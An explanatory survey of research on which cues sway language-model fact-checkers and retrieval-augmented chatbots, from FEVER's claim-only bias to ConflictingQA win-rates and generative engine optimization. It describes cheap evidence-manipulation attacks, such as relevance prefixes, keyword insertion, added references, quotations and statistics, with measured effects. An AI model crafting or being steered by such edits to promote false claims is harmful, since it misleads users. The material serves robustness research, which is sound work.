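# Which Cues Make Evidence Convincing to Language Models: Relevance, Style, Citations, Sources and Position

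## What is a claim verifier, and which cues fooled the earlier ones?

A claim verifier is a system that reads a claim and some evidence and judges whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Interest in these systems grew because false statements spread on social media much faster than human fact-checkers can check them. Recent verifiers mostly use large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given. A chatbot with web search does a similar job when it reads a handful of pages, some of which may contradict each other, and settles on an answer. Researchers want to know what makes the model favor one page over another, and whether it has much to do with which page is right.

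Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, divide automated fact-checking into four stages. Claim detection picks out statements that are specific and important enough to check. Evidence retrieval searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the claim. Verdict prediction assigns a label, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and some systems then write a justification. Most experiments concentrate on retrieval and verdict prediction. In the usual arrangement, described by Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a retriever scores the documents in a collection against the claim and passes the K best to a verifier, which predicts the label from the claim and those documents.

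The retriever's score measures how close a document is to the claim. TF-IDF, an old method that still serves as a baseline, ranks documents by how much their words overlap with the claim's, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Newer retrievers compare numerical representations of meaning. Neither kind of score measures whether the document is correct. Length can also affect retrieval, and Usmanova and colleagues found that on two of their four datasets, longer documents were retrieved more often, whether or not they were relevant, because they contained more words close to the claim.

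When the verifier is a language model, the retrieved documents go into its prompt, the text it reads before answering. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and chatbots use it for ordinary questions as well as for fact-checks. The verifier's accuracy then depends heavily on what the retriever finds. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the open web. The model chose the right label 81.0% of the time with the claim alone, 87.3% with evidence selected by human annotators, and 38.1% with evidence selected by TF-IDF. The prompt was the same for both sets of evidence, so the 49-point difference between them came from the quality of the evidence alone. Some of the drop with TF-IDF may have occurred because the model was following its instructions. The labels included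 one for insufficient evidence, and a verifier given useless passages has good reason to choose it. TF-IDF's top five results recovered only about an eighth of the relevant AVeriTeC documents.

### Fine-tuned and prompted verifiers

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how verdict prediction moved from hand-written rules to several generations of neural networks, and then to general language models. Two designs are relevant here, and they fail in different ways.

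A fine-tuned verifier is a smaller model, such as BERT or DeBERTa, that researchers train on labelled pairs of claim and evidence. The network processes the claim and evidence together, joined by a separator, and converts its internal summary of them into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the network over tens of thousands of pairs to reduce the error between these probabilities and the annotators' labels. Any pattern that predicts the label can reduce that error, so if a phrase in the claim does, the network will learn to use it, and the evidence may contribute very little.

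A prompted verifier is a general language model that is asked to judge a claim. The prompt describes the task, defines the labels and supplies the claim, with or without evidence. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. Chain-of-thought prompting also asks the model to reason step by step. Prompting doesn't change the network, so it doesn't train the model to associate particular phrases with particular labels.

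Prompted verifiers can often judge a claim without any evidence, because the general models they rely on have already learned many facts. Bernardelle and colleagues measured this on five open models. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia text and tables, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62% from the claim alone and 82% with the annotators' evidence. On ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83% without evidence and 84% with it. A correct verdict on a climate claim is therefore little sign that the model used the evidence. This is one reason experimenters who want to study how models use evidence prefer conflicting passages.

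The two designs differ in training and can use the same model. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B both ways on claims from FEVER, the dataset behind most of the early work, with the annotators' evidence supplied. The model scored 90.3% when fine-tuned and 89.3% when prompted.

### One claim, two passages

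FEVEROUS contains the false claim that the eggs of the Malaysian plover, a small beach-nesting bird, take 50 days to incubate. The true figure is about 30. Suppose a retriever returns two passages, both invented for this illustration. Passage A comes from ornithologists who watched nests for ten seasons. Halfway through a dull paragraph on parental care, it mentions that chicks emerged after about 30 days. Passage B comes from a beach hotel's blog. It opens with the question "How long are Malaysian plover eggs incubated?", gives the answer "50 days" in the next sentence, adds that science has settled the matter beyond doubt, and ends with a footnote number with no matching footnote.

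The two passages are conflicting evidence because they appear in the same prompt and support different answers. They differ in reliability, meaning how likely each source is to be right about the matter in question. The ornithologists counted days at nests, while the hotel had no way to know the answer and little reason to care. Its blog may still be reliable on other subjects, such as breakfast hours.

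They also differ in their cues. A cue is any feature of a piece of evidence, other than what it says about the claim, that can change how much weight a model gives it. Passage B has the wording of the question, a confident tone and a citation mark. An editor could add all three to Passage A without changing its figure of 30 days, or remove them from Passage B without changing its 50, and neither source would become more or less likely to be right. Web pages differ in many such ways at once, and ConflictingQA, a dataset of contested questions with real pages on both sides, is designed for studying how models respond to these differences.

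The features that fooled earlier verifiers were cruder than this, and they were mostly in the claim and not in the evidence.

### Guessing the label from the claim

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a collection of about 185,000 claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Annotators produced its false claims by altering true ones, and people who do this many times develop habits, such as changing "X acted in the film" to "X did not act in the film" because negation is the quickest way to make a claim false.

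Tal Schuster, Darsh Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, measured how well a model could predict the labels from those habits. They trained BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence. It scored 61.7% on the development set, where always guessing the same label scores 33.3% because SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO are equally common. NSMN, the leading entry in the first FEVER competition, used the evidence and scored 69.7%.

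That eight-point gap understates how useful the evidence was, because BERT is a stronger network than the one inside NSMN. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) gives a fairer comparison because it uses RoBERTa both with and without evidence. RoBERTa was right 61.5% of the time from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. On claims labelled only SUPPORTS or REFUTES, the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%. Evidence helped a good deal, but the model labelled most claims correctly without it, especially on the two-label task.

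To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of adjacent words by a statistic called local mutual information. For a phrase w and a label l it is

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) ).

The logarithm is large when claims containing the phrase carry the label far more often than claims in general do. The factor p(w, l) in front of it keeps phrases that occur only once or twice from filling the ranking. The top phrase for REFUTES was "did not". In the training set, 83% of the claims containing it were labeled REFUTES, compared with only about one in five claims overall. In the development set, 90% of the claims containing it had that label. "Yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" showed the same pattern. The group estimated that such phrases could identify about a third of the REFUTES claims in the development set. The phrases that predicted SUPPORTS,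 such as "at least", carried over less well from training to development data.

A classifier might also do well on claims alone because it has stored knowledge about the world. To check this, the group trained an older network, InferSent, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones. Knowledge stored in the word representations accounted for about three points, and the random version still beat the constant guess by more than twenty.

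#### The symmetric test set

A verifier that judges by the claim has a plain defect: its verdict cannot change when the evidence does. Schuster and colleagues offer the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep failed ever to win a Wimbledon title, which was true until she won one in July 2019. Their test set turns this defect into a score. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote by hand a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. Then they crossed the two, so that each claim also met the other's evidence, which reversed the label. The case of Aristotle, with the evidence abridged, looks like this:

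| Claim | Evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | He joined Plato's Academy in Athens and stayed until he was thirty-seven. | SUPPORTS |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | He missed his chance to join the Academy and never saw the city. | SUPPORTS |
| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | He missed his chance to join the Academy and never saw the city. | REFUTES |
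| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | He joined Plato's Academy in Athens and stayed until he was thirty-seven. | REFUTES |

Every claim now appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. As a result, "did not" no longer predicts the label, and a classifier that uses only the claim must score exactly 50%. The group built 956 of these claim-evidence pairs from 239 originals. Two people who relabelled 285 of them agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

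The accuracy of all three verifiers in the test fell most of the way to chance. NSMN dropped from 81.8% on the ordinary SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs to 58.7% on the symmetric ones. ESIM, a simpler relative of NSMN, dropped from 80.8% to 55.9%, and BERT, this time given the evidence, dropped from 86.2% to 58.3%.

The group then tried to remove the bias from the training data by giving each training example i an extra weight α(i), so that it counted 1 + α(i) times. They took each phrase's largest share with any one label, added these shares up over the whole vocabulary, and chose the weights that minimized this sum plus a penalty on large weights. After reweighting, "did not" went with REFUTES 35% of the time, close to the one third expected by chance. Accuracy on the symmetric set rose by only about three points, to 59.3% for ESIM and 61.6% for BERT, while accuracy on ordinary FEVER pairs dropped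 by 4.8 points for ESIM and 1.6 for BERT.

If single phrases were the whole problem, the gain should have been larger than three points. The networks may have picked up subtler patterns than a list of phrases can capture. The new pairs may also have been hard for a separate reason. Much of their evidence is false (Aristotle did live in Athens), and BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, so a verifier that resists such evidence may be relying on facts learned in training rather than on the wording of the claim. The symmetric set clearly shows that these models did not reason reliably from the evidence they were given, but it is less clear how much of the shortfall came from "did not" and similar phrases.

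In newer datasets, a claim's wording alone can still help predict its label, to varying degrees. Usmanova and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on only the weighted words of each claim. Its macro-F1, a measure that counts each label equally, beat random guessing by 6.5 points on SciFact, which has expert-written claims, 13.7 on AVeriTeC and 26.7 on ClimateCheck, which draws on social media posts. They put the noise from doubtful labels at around five points, so the SciFact gain may mean little, but the ClimateCheck gain is too large to dismiss that way. The problem also remains in FEVER, where claim-only models that Leite and colleagues fine-tuned in 2026 scored between 81% and 84% on the two-label version.

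### Breaking verifiers on purpose

While Schuster's group was measuring the bias, the organisers of FEVER held a contest to exploit the weaknesses of systems trained on the dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*). Builders submitted verifiers, breakers then wrote up to 1,000 new claims each to defeat them, and fixers used some of those claims to improve the verifiers. The organisers marked systems by FEVER score, which gives credit for a supported or refuted claim only if the system also produces the right evidence. A system's "resilience" was its average FEVER score on the breakers' claims, weighted towards breakers whose claims were grammatical and correctly labelled.

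Every system's score fell sharply. The NSMN team's entry had a FEVER score of 64.2% on the original test and a resilience of 30.5%. Papelo had the highest resilience, at 37.3%, and the lowest original score of any system except the organisers' baseline.

Some breakers wrote claims that needed facts from several pages or arithmetic on dates ("4 years before 2005"), and a system can fail those because it lacks reasoning ability, not because it relies on shortcuts. The attack most relevant to the lexical question replaced words with substitutes. The eight systems had looked competent on FEVER's own phrasing, but after this modest change they chose the right label for 71 claims only 29% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing among three labels. The samples were small, and results varied widely between systems.

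### The same edits, put to prompted models

A prompted verifier has not been trained on the patterns in FEVER's labels, so word-level edits might cause it fewer errors. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested this by making 16 kinds of edit to FEVER claims while leaving the evidence unchanged. They compared a fine-tuned BERT with prompted versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, which are open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and Mistral, in per cent, under some of the edits.

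| Edit to the claim | BERT, fine-tuned | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Contractions ("did not" to "didn't") | 81.4 | 70.3 | 81.9 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 81.4 | 69.7 | 81.2 |
| "And true is true" added three times | 80.3 | 66.5 | 77.5 |
| Shuffled word order | 73.2 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Heavy LEET spelling ("M3xican") | 48.7 | 46.6 | 43.0 |

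Synonyms lowered BERT's accuracy by nearly 13 points and zero-shot Mistral's by three. Prompting therefore seems less sensitive to this edit, though BERT was still more accurate after it than zero-shot Mistral was before it. Much of BERT's fall may also come from some difference between the clean and edited test sets that is unrelated to any particular edit. Turning "did not" into "didn't" should affect a minority of claims and confuse almost nobody, yet it lowered BERT's accuracy as much as the synonyms did, and most of the mild edits left BERT at 81% or 82%.

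The edits do not always preserve the meaning either. One of the synonym examples in Mamta and Cocarascu turns the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard", which is not a film. In another example, swapping adjacent characters changes the year 1997 to 1979, which makes a true claim false. The label stayed at "supported", so the two models that answered "refuted" were recorded as fooled. Nobody has counted how many of the reported failures are of this sort.

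Leite and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing fine-tuned and prompted versions of the same model. When given the annotators' evidence, their three fine-tuned verifiers scored 8 to 10 points lower on FEVER after synonym substitution. Across synonyms, character noise, word swaps and paraphrase, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B dropped from 90.3% to between 81% and 87%. The prompted version dropped from 89.3% to between 81% and 86%, so prompting did not protect it. Mistral's apparent steadiness in FactEval may therefore be due more to BERT's strange results, or to Mistral's lower starting point, than to any general advantage of prompted verifiers.

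Most tests on newer models don't involve ordinary fact-checking, but their results point in a consistent direction. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, added typing errors to one word in ten on four reading and reasoning benchmarks. The average accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of 2026, fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with mistyped keys and to 85.8% with transposed letters. With extended reasoning switched on, its accuracy was lower, at 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Filler such as "um" and "you know" made almost no difference to the four open models in the main experiments.

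Results are more mixed for claims about quantities. *NumPert* (2025) reports that models with extended reasoning often became more accurate when an edit changed only a number's notation or rounding, while many open models without extended reasoning became less accurate. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on edited numerical claims substantially outperformed GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so being larger or newer does not by itself make a model robust to small edits.

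Misspellings harm a model in a different way from how "did not" misled BERT. Zhu and colleagues trace the harm from typing errors to the step in which software cuts text into the units a model processes. A mistyped word breaks into rare fragments, which draw too much of the model's attention, and the original word is partly lost. Several of the FactEval failures fit this description, since models that met disguised letters often switched to "not enough information". "Did not" is good English, and it pushed the verdict towards one particular label. Someone who wants a false claim to pass needs to push the verdict in a chosen direction, and random errors are poorly suited to that.

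### When does a cue count as a shortcut?

Giving weight to something other than the content of a passage is not in itself a mistake. Careful readers do it all the time. A cue deserves the name of shortcut when it meets three conditions:

1. It moves the verdict when the content is fixed.
2. It does not track reliability.
3. An attacker can set it cheaply across many claims.

Testing whether a cue changes the verdict requires paired versions of the same material that differ only in that cue, across enough claims to rule out chance. The film title and the altered year show how hard it is to guarantee that the content stays the same. The symmetric test set instead keeps the claim fixed and changes the evidence, to test whether the verdict changes with it.

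A cue can track reliability in one collection of documents but not in another. In FEVER, the phrase "did not" predicted the label very well because of how one group of annotators wrote the claims, and it stopped doing so once other people wrote them. Any cue that worked on past data may fail in the same way, and it is most likely to fail when people have a motive to imitate it.

That is why the conditions include the effort needed to produce a cue. An attacker who wants to promote the hotel's 50 days can add the question as a heading, a confident adverb and a footnote number in seconds, then use a script to do the same for ten thousand other claims. Observing plover nests for ten seasons takes far more effort. The risk is not just hypothetical, since Liu and colleagues catalogue 13 published attacks that tamper with evidence and 38 that tamper with claims.

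A source's record is the clearest example of a cue that should count. If the ornithologists have been right about nesting birds for decades, that is a reason to prefer their figure even before comparing the two passages in detail. A record meets the condition about movement, as it should, but fails the other two because it tracks reliability almost by definition and can't be acquired quickly.

A model reading a prompt, however, has no direct access to the record. It sees only a name, and how easy that name is to fake depends on how the system put it there. If the software attaches the web address from which it fetched the page, a forger has to gain control of that site. But if the name is part of the passage, the hotel can type "according to ornithologists" as easily as it typed "50 days".

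## Do models believe a document because it closely matches the question?

In the plover example, the hotel's blog opened with the exact question a user would type. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether such a close match makes a model more likely to adopt a passage's answer. It did in most of the five models they tried, all from 2023, while references, extra information and a neutral tone had little or no effect. They concluded that models rely too much on relevance. Their experiments show fairly well that relevance matters, but whether models give it too much weight is harder to settle, because the answer depends on details of the experimental design.

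### Building ConflictingQA

Wan and colleagues wanted unambiguous questions on which real web pages disagree. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write yes-or-no questions in 191 categories, from pharmacology to ufology. Typical examples are "Are electric cars really green?" and "Do older people need less sleep?"

A second model turned each question into two search queries, one for each answer. For "is aspartame safe?", one query stated that aspartame is safe and the other that it is harmful. The group took the top 20 Google results for each query and reduced each page to raw text, without adding its web address or publication date.

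A search for "aspartame is safe" also returns pages that argue the opposite. The group therefore asked two models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant, which answer each page supported, and kept only the pages on which the models agreed. The group then split each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used TAS-B, a retriever that compares meanings, to score how closely each window matched the question. They kept only the highest-scoring window from each page, and dropped pages where that window scored below 95.

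The last filter showed the model under test each passage alongside a dummy website that contained only the sentence "This website has no text". A passage stayed in the dataset only if the model gave the answer that the passage was supposed to support, so each model had its own version of the dataset. The version for LLaMA-2 Chat, an open model from Meta, had 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

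### Scoring a passage by its win-rate

In the main experiment a model receives a question and two passages, one for each answer, and must reply with only "Yes" or "No". A passage's win-rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it. For a passage p_yes that supports "Yes" on question q,

WR(p_yes, q) = average, over all p in P(q, no), of 1[ f(p_yes, p, q) = yes ].

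P(q, no) is the set of passages that support "No", and f is the model's answer after reading both passages. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the answer is "Yes" and 0 otherwise.

The order of the passages alone can change the answer, so Wan and colleagues tested every pair in both orders. Suppose the question is "Do Malaysian plover eggs take 50 days to hatch?" and the hotel's passage, which supports "Yes", is paired in turn with five passages that support "No". The five opposing passages and the model's answers are invented for this example.

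| Opposing passage | Answer with the hotel first | Answer with the hotel second |
|---|---|---|
| Ornithologists | Yes | No |
| Field guide | Yes | Yes |
| Museum page | Yes | No |
| Zoo website | No | No |
| Travel forum | Yes | Yes |

The hotel wins six of the ten trials, so its win-rate is 60%. Using only one order would have given a misleading figure of either 80% or 40%. Wan and colleagues required at least five opponents for each passage, because a rate calculated from one or two would be mostly noise. In the LLaMA-2 version, 912 passages met this minimum.

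A win-rate measures only how persuasive a passage is, not whether it is correct. The hotel wins most of its trials here with a wrong number, and many ConflictingQA questions have no agreed answer to check against. When Wan and colleagues asked a model how credible it found each passage, the ratings bore little relation to the win-rates.

### Which passages won

The group compared win-rates with six properties that software can measure. Two of them describe how close a passage is to the question: its TAS-B similarity score, and the longest run of words it shares with the question. The other four describe the text itself:

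- readability, calculated from the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word
- the number of different words
- how positive the sentiment is
- perplexity, which is how surprising a language model (here the older GPT-2) finds the wording.

Some models lean towards "Yes" or "No" whatever they read. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the group balanced each sample so that both answers to a question had equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing passages.

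A passage's similarity to the question correlated strongly with its win-rate in every model except GPT-4. The length of the run of words it shared with the question also correlated with win-rate, but more weakly. Readability and vocabulary did not correlate with win-rate in any model. Sentiment and perplexity had small effects that varied between models. With LLaMA-2, passages with less surprising wording won slightly more often.

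GPT-4 may be an exception only because its sample was too small to detect a moderate preference for similar passages. After balancing, it had 38 passages, while the other models had between 242 and 334. With 38 independent samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.13 for 242 samples. The balancing might explain the small sample. If a model gives the same answer to a question whichever passages it reads, only passages on one side win, and there are none on the other side to balance them. If this happened with GPT-4, it was often answering from something other than the two passages.

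Three of the four models that did show the pattern also belong to the same open model family, since the tested versions of Vicuna and WizardLM are both LLaMA-2 with further training. The fourth is Claude Instant.

### Editing the passages

Pages that closely match a question may also differ from other pages in other ways. For example, a page devoted to a single question might argue the point better. To isolate the effect of relevance, Wan and colleagues edited passages, mostly using Claude Instant, and measured how the win-rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of each passage, a change that hardly affects style or relevance.

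The table lists the ten edits, with the average length of the longest run of words that the edited passage shared with the question.

| Edit | Intended to change | Longest shared run (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix naming the question | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite to be more relevant | Relevance | 5.08 |
| Add one sentence that makes the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.64 |
| Add sentences with keywords from the question | Relevance | 2.47 |
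| Add information on the wider topic | Style | 2.46 |
| Add a fake author's name and phone number | Style | 2.41 |
| Add scientific references | Style | 2.38 |
| Rewrite to sound more confident | Style | 2.17 |
| Rewrite to sound more objective | Style | 2.15 |
| Rewrite in technical language | Style | 1.97 |

The relevance edits raised win rates well above the control, while the style edits tended to leave them unchanged or lower them. Wan and colleagues show the sizes of these effects in a chart, not a table.

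The prefix is the most striking of the ten. It consists of "The following text is about the question:" followed by the question, and it adds no evidence. Because it takes so little effort to write, it is attractive for generative engine optimization, the practice of writing pages so that chatbots will use them.

### Relevance or clarity?

Two of the four relevance edits did more than bring the passage closer to the question. For one, Claude was instructed to add a single sentence that made the answer "obviously" yes. If the question is whether producing bottled water takes more water than the bottle holds, the new sentence might state that it does, which adds a claim about the disputed point to the passage. For the other, the relevance rewrite, Claude was instructed to emphasize the sentences that answer the question. A model that prefers these edited passages may be responding to a clearer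 answer.

The keyword edit is a cleaner test because its instruction was to leave the existing sentences alone and not to alter the underlying content. It barely lengthened the run of words shared with the question, to 2.47 from 2.41 when the group added only a name and phone number. Any effect the keywords had on a passage therefore did not come from repeating a long phrase from the question.

The style edits that made passages more technical or objective also reduced their overlap with the question, so these passages may have lost partly because they had become less relevant. The rewriting could also weaken the claim. In one example from the paper, a passage calls the office telephone "secure—probably more secure than a cell phone". When Claude rewrote the passage to be more objective, it wrote only that landlines "may offer more secure communication". A model that gave the new version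 less weight would be reacting to the more hesitant claim as well as the more neutral tone.

The prefix is therefore the best evidence that relevance alone has an effect, but it has two weaknesses. First, the group edited only the passages that supported "Yes". If reading the question an extra time makes a model more likely to answer "Yes", these passages' win-rates would rise for a reason unrelated to relevance. Adding the prefix to "No" passages would test this, since their win-rates should also rise if relevance is responsible. Second, the prefix comes at the start of the passage, while the control sentence comes at the end. A better control would be a prefix of the same form that names an unrelated question.

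The wording of the questions raises a related concern. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, object that Wan and colleagues did not control for whether their prompts were neutral. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that, on health questions, models agreed with the correct answer most often when the user's phrasing pointed towards it and least often when the phrasing pointed away. But a constant bias towards "Yes" would not explain the ConflictingQA results, because the correlations use balanced samples and, in the editing tests, the bias would affect the control as much as the prefix. It would be a problem only if the prefix made the bias stronger, which editing "No" passages would also reveal.

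*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) also had difficulty separating relevance from clarity. In its experiment, each model answered factual questions from two passages of nearly equal length, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. Only one of the two led to the correct answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4 answered 91% of the questions correctly when the generated passage was the correct one, but only 18% when the Wikipedia passage was. The generated passages were also closer to the questions. On a second dataset, TriviaQA, their average word overlap with the question was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the Wikipedia passages, even though the generated passages in that comparison led to the wrong answer.

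The researchers sorted the questions into five equal groups by the size of this gap in similarity. In general, the wider the gap, the more the models favored the generated passage. But the researchers noticed in examples that the passages closer to the question also tended to state their answers more directly, often in the question's own words, while the others required the reader to recognize a synonym or draw an inference. They tried to vary similarity on its own but gave up because they could not get a language model to write a passage that answered the question without resembling it. Relevance and clarity may be hard to separate in any natural text.

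In that study too, preference depended on more than similarity. The researchers also compared complete generated passages with ones cut off before the point was complete, matching them for similarity and length. They scored preference from −1 (always following Wikipedia) to 1 (always following the generated passage). On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 with complete passages and 0.49 with passages that stopped early, even though the cut came at the end of a sentence.

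### When is closeness to the question a good reason?

A passage can help answer a question only if it is about that question. One ConflictingQA question asks whether coral snakes live in Africa. The "Yes" passage states that Old World coral snakes do. The "No" passage lists places in the southern United States where coral snakes occur but does not mention Africa, so the two passages don't contradict each other. A model that follows the "Yes" passage is right to choose the more relevant one.

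Once both passages address the question, a slightly closer match is a much weaker reason to believe one of them. The hotel's figure for how many days plover eggs take to hatch is easier to find than the ornithologists', but that doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

Most of ConflictingQA should be closer to the plover case than to the coral snake case. Every passage scored at least 95 for similarity, two models agreed on which answer it supported, and the model under test could also identify that answer. Because these filters removed off-topic pages, the remaining differences in similarity give a model little reason to trust one passage over another. This is the best argument that the models gave relevance too much weight. But the filters also make it impossible to tell how much the preference for relevance helps in ordinary use, where a retriever often returns irrelevant pages and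 a model needs some way to set them aside.

Other features of the design made it harder for the models to judge reliability. The prompt did not show a passage's source or publication date unless the passage mentioned either. It also told the models to use only the information in the two passages, so a model with reason to doubt that such a small bird needs 50 days to hatch its eggs would have to ignore that doubt. The instruction was sensible, because Wan and colleagues wanted to study the effect of the evidence rather than the models' existing beliefs. But it meant the models favored relevance in a setting where they had few better signs of reliability. They might give relevance less weight when they can see that one passage comes from a hotel.

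The comparison with people is also indirect. Wan and colleagues write that models ignore features that people find important, but their evidence about people comes from earlier studies in which people judged the credibility of websites. The models in their experiment instead had to answer a question from two extracts of plain text. Nobody gave people the same pairs of passages with the same instructions. Readers in a hurry might, like the models, side with the passage that answers the question most directly.

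Stronger evidence that closeness can mislead comes from questions with known answers. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, studied passages that resemble a question but do not contain its answer. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", such a passage might give the birth date of his son Robert. They asked models to answer from a single passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if it did not contain the answer, and defined the distracting effect of passage p on question q as

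DE(p, q) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score near 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer when it should decline. The higher a retriever had ranked one of these useless passages, the more it distracted the model. Adding a second program to re-rank the results, a common way to improve retrieval, made the useless passages near the top even more distracting. The pattern held for all seven models in the study, which came from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families and ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters. These passages closely matched the question but did not help answer it, so the models were clearly wrong to use them. The test suggests that a passage's resemblance to the question can mislead models as well as retrievers, though it does not show which of two opposing passages a model would believe.

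### Do newer models behave the same way?

No one appears to have repeated the relevance experiments of Wan and colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest in design is Naphade (2026), *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, which used a similarly built dataset, GroupQA, with 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents. Naphade tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B, but studied the number, repetition and order of documents. Naphade took the paragraph most similar to the question from each document and did not compare more and less similar ones, so the results don't show whether the relevance finding holds for newer models.

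Two other studies measured similarity in different settings, and the first suggests the finding may not carry over to fact-checking. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built DRUID, a dataset of 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and 5,490 pieces of evidence, most of them retrieved from the web. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and an older open model, Pythia 6.9B, each claim first alone and then with one piece of evidence. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for "True", "False" and "None" moved in the direction the evidence supported.

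Hagström and colleagues found that similarity between claim and evidence correlated only weakly with how far models followed the evidence on DRUID. On ConflictQA (not to be confused with ConflictingQA), an artificial dataset with many passages written by language models, word overlap had the strongest correlation of any feature they measured when the evidence supported the claim. They suggest that real claims and real evidence are too varied for similarity to predict much by itself. They also found that models were more likely to follow refuting evidence when it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such articles address the claim directly. That would fit the idea that clarity matters more than word overlap.

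DRUID does not directly contradict ConflictingQA. Its models read one piece of evidence at a time, so they never had to choose between two passages, and similarity may matter most when two passages are otherwise equally convincing. A commercial ranking program had also picked the retrieved evidence for its relevance to the claim, which may have left too little variation in similarity for a strong correlation to appear. Even so, the effect was small in DRUID, which is much closer to a claim verifier's work than ConflictingQA's debating questions are.

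The other study, *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026), examines where the preference comes from by following four models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families through the later stages of training. For each stage, the researchers calculated the probability that a case where the model answered in line with its passage had higher similarity than a case where it did not. A value of 0.5 means similarity made no difference.

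The preference for similar passages rose in all four models during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on instructions paired with good responses. It rose on DRUID and on two sets of questions whose passages give false answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model tracked step by step, accuracy did not improve along with it. The next stage trains the model on pairs of responses, one that raters chose and one that they rejected. During that stage, the preference in Llama-3.2-1B fell back to about where it had started, while in Llama-3.1-8B it grew.

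Wangsajaya and colleagues trace the difference to the training pairs. In the smaller model's data, chosen and rejected responses had almost the same word overlap with the prompt, at 0.158 and 0.150. In the larger model's data, the figures were 0.192 and 0.161, a gap about four times as wide. The explanation fitted the two sets of questions better than it fitted DRUID, and it rests on only two training datasets. If it is right, a model's preference for passages that echo the question depends partly on the examples its developer used. A model released in 2026 could then have a stronger preference than LLaMA-2 had, or hardly any.

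## Do length, tone and formatting change which evidence wins?

The hotel could also make its post longer, more confident in tone or easier to skim. Whether that helps depends on the model's task. A claim verifier that reads the post alongside the ornithologists' passage must choose one figure. A chatbot writing an answer with citations can quote both, so it may mention the hotel even if it accepts the ornithologists' figure. A model that grades two finished answers picks the better one, often without any passage to check them against. The same model can prefer a style in one task but not in another.

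### Getting quoted in an answer

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* and tested nine methods. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model edit one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again. Some edits changed only the presentation, while others added keywords, references, quotations or statistics.

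Their main measure of visibility is the share of the answer that cites the page, with early sentences counting for more. For a source c and an answer r, it is

visibility(c, r) = [ sum, over sentences s that cite c, of |s| × e^(−pos(s)/|S|) ] / [ sum, over all sentences s in r, of |s| ].

Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and |S| is the number of sentences. The group then rescaled the five sources' scores to add up to 100%. If an answer has four equally long sentences, each citing a different source, the first source gets about 35% of the visibility and the last about 17%.

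| Edit to the page | Visibility (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7 |
| Unusual words | 20.5 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 |
| References | 24.6 |
| More fluent sentences | 24.7 |
| Statistics | 25.2 |
| Quotations | 27.2 |

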